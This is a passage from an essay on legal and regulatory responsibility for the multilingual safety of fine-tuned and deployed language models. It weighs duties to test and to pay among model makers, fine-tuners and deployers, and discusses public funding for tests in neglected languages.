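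The duty to test should cover only the languages in which someone offers the product. The volunteer would test in Wolof, and perhaps in French because many users mix the two, and label the adapter as untested in every other language. The Wolof test is needed because improving the model's Wolof can also make its answers to dangerous requests more usable. An agency that sells to shops would have to ask each shop which languages its customers write in.

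Companies will also rearrange their work to avoid a costly duty. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, report in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that businesses typically try not to become providers under the Act because of the cost. One example is Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers. It took legal advice and concluded that it is usually a distributor, partly because it adds instructions and documents to other companies' models without altering them.

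If fine-tuning brought heavy duties, more firms would choose not to fine-tune. Those firms would cause no spillover through the weights, but their Korean customers would still be using an assistant that nobody had tested in Korean. A duty to test the finished product would cover firms whether or not they fine-tune.

### The deployer

Only the deployer can see who its users are. It can count the Korean messages in its logs, send them to the original model or to a person, and turn off the service in Korean. It also chose to put an AI system between itself and its customers. It is the only company in the chain whose name and address an injured person would know.

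The objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it often can't see the change that caused the harm. Cobbe and colleagues made this point about an early draft of the AI Act, which could have made companies at the end of the chain responsible for how others had trained and tested a model. Such companies can't meet those duties, so they have an incentive to pretend that they do. Schnurr has a related worry that, for high-risk systems, the law could burden a very large number of ordinary employers and universities if it too easily turns users of a general-purpose assistant into providers.

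Liability may also lead the deployer to exclude people. In the invented example, Korean customers cost the shop €160 a year in expected damages. If they bring in only €100 of profit, the shop does best to block Korean. If they bring in €300, it does best to serve them, leave the assistant untested and pay any damages. Strict liability therefore gives the customer in Munich a right to compensation, but it gives the shop no reason to test unless a test costs less than €160.

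Blocking a language moves the harm from the few people who would have received unsafe answers to everyone who writes in that language. The shop pays when an unsafe answer injures someone, while a customer who gets no answer usually bears that loss alone. The shop therefore has an incentive to block even when blocking does more harm than good.

Regulators could correct the imbalance by letting a shop close its assistant to Korean speakers only if it gives them another way to get help, such as emailing a person. That condition seems essential for a public service.

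### Each for what it could see and control

Since every company in the chain lacks something, many writers want to divide the responsibility. Teichmann would do so by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses similar criteria, namely contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. In the Munich case, the agency had the most control over the change and IBM had the most capability. Both could have foreseen the risk, and all three companies benefited.

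Such lists are fair, but they don't specify what each company should do. If three companies share a duty to test the model in Korean, each may assume that another has done it. Judging companies by what they knew is also awkward, because a company that never tests knows the least and so would bear the least blame. It makes more sense to judge each company by what it could have found out at a reasonable cost.

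Cobbe and colleagues describe rulings under European data protection law in which the EU's Court of Justice held several organisations responsible for one chain of data processing, each for the parts it influenced. The court gave more weight to the facts than to the contracts. But jointly responsible organisations have to agree on who does what, which is hard when they don't know each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have still documented little of who depends on whom. Cobbe and colleagues offer the principle that accountability should follow what each company actually does, but no concrete scheme for applying it.

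The problem is easier if we separate the duty to test from the duty to pay. One named company should have to test, so that no company can wait for another to do it. Several companies can share the duty to pay, as long as the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. EU product liability law already lets victims do this, but no law yet names a company that has to test the shop's assistant in Korean. According to a review of the supply-chain paper for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, the problem of many hands has already led to calls for strict liability for algorithmic systems. Strict liability would settle who pays without anyone first having to work out which company in the chain was at fault, but companies would still skip testing wherever a test costs more than the expected damages.

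### Public money for languages that no market will pay for

The shop in the example won't spend €400 to avoid €160 in damages. Most of that €400 would go on work that every shop needs but none wants to pay for, such as writing Korean test questions, finding human readers and checking an automatic judge against them. If a public body did this work once and shared the results, each shop's remaining cost might fall to €50. Testing would then cost the shop less than the damages it avoids, and strict liability would start to work as Calabresi intended.

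The argument is stronger for languages whose speakers are few or poor, where even the agency and the model maker may see no return. Security is another reason, because anyone can exploit the language with the weakest safeguards. The joint exercise in ten languages showed that public institutes can organise such tests.

Taxpayers might fairly object to subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, but a levy on large model makers or a fee for commercial use of the tests would meet that objection. Developers could train their models on published questions, so the public body would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. Somebody would also have to decide which languages to test first, and a government may neglect the language of a minority it dislikes. Public tests would not compensate anyone, so the victim of a bankrupt shop would still need compulsory insurance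 or a compensation fund.

### What developers, campaigners and speakers have asked for

Developers mostly ask for better information and limited duties. Peppin and colleagues recommend that developers report which languages their models cover, work on multilingual safety throughout training and employ annotators who speak different languages and come from different cultures. They also argue that this work benefits everyone, because training on more languages improved their models' overall performance. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it also has a commercial interest in this work. In its comments on the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the industry sought to narrow the duty to test.

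Firms that build on other companies' models complain about their suppliers. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that built chatbots on GPT-4 and struggled to get the documentation it needed from OpenAI. They find that vendors' poor communication leaves it unclear who is accountable for what. Yet they call the Act's duties for makers of ordinary general-purpose models manageable, which weakens the claim that any new duty would overwhelm small firms.

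Civil society groups have put more of the burden on large companies. In 2023 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, called on companies to disclose the languages in which they use language models, and on funders to support researchers from communities that speak neglected languages. Amnesty International also put the burden on a large company when it criticized Meta over Ethiopia.

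The clearest demands from people who were harmed also concern Facebook rather than fine-tuning. The petitioners in Kenya want a victims' fund from Meta. A fund suits harms spread over many people better than individual lawsuits do, because nobody has to prove which post caused which injury.

Some communities care as much about control as about money. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers gave it, and has declined to hand the data to large technology companies. A public programme that collected test questions in small languages could meet the same resistance if the speakers had no say in who used the questions. Paying native speakers to write them, as Cohere did for eight languages, would not by itself give the speakers a say.

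### How the answer changes with the route

The next table shows the division that seems best supported for each of the four routes. The deployer should always pay the injured user first, because the user can find the deployer. The last column shows who should ultimately bear the cost.

| Route | Who should test | Who should bear the final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One fine-tuned version serves several languages | The fine-tuner, in the languages that the deployer names | The fine-tuner if it skipped the test; the deployer if it failed to name the language |
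| 2. The model maker puts one market's training into the common model | The model maker | The model maker |
| 3. Someone republishes an adapter and others reuse it | The firm that puts the adapter into a product | That firm, unless the uploader hid a known fault |
| 4. A newer version replaces the base model under an existing product | The model maker for the model; the deployer for the product | The model maker if it gave too little notice or hid a bad result; otherwise the deployer |

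In the first route, the agency can test the model most cheaply, but it doesn't know which languages the shop's customers speak. The shop, which can't easily test the model, could list those languages in their contract. If the shop had listed Korean, the agency should reimburse it for the €20,000 it paid the customer in Munich. If the shop had listed only English and Chinese, it should bear the loss.

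The case for holding the model maker responsible is strongest in the second route. The maker chose the new training data and can compare the old and new models. One test by the maker would protect every firm that builds on the model. Otherwise, thousands of shops would have to repeat that test without knowing what changed. The worry that liability would lead makers to close open models is weak here, because the maker would be answering only for its own training.

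In the third route, the person who uploaded the adapter may be a student who earns nothing from it and doesn't know that a travel agency in another country is using it. The travel agency chose to use an unknown file to serve paying customers. If it blended two adapters, only the agency has the combination to test. The uploader should still state which languages they tested, and Hugging Face could make that a required field with almost no effort. An uploader who sells adapters to businesses is in the same position as the agency and should have the same duties.

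The fourth route divides the work according to who decided on the change. A shop that chooses to upgrade to a newer model should retest its assistant as if it were new. If the maker is retiring the old model, the shop has no real choice, so the maker should publish results for each language and keep both versions running long enough for customers to compare them.

Sometimes the fault lies in a combination of systems that nobody upstream has seen, such as when a hospital feeds one company's risk scores into another company's alarm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists such interactions among the reasons why no single member of a chain can sensibly answer for the whole. Still, only the hospital can test the two systems together, so it should have that duty. But it can do this only if the supplier of the risk scores tells it when they have changed.
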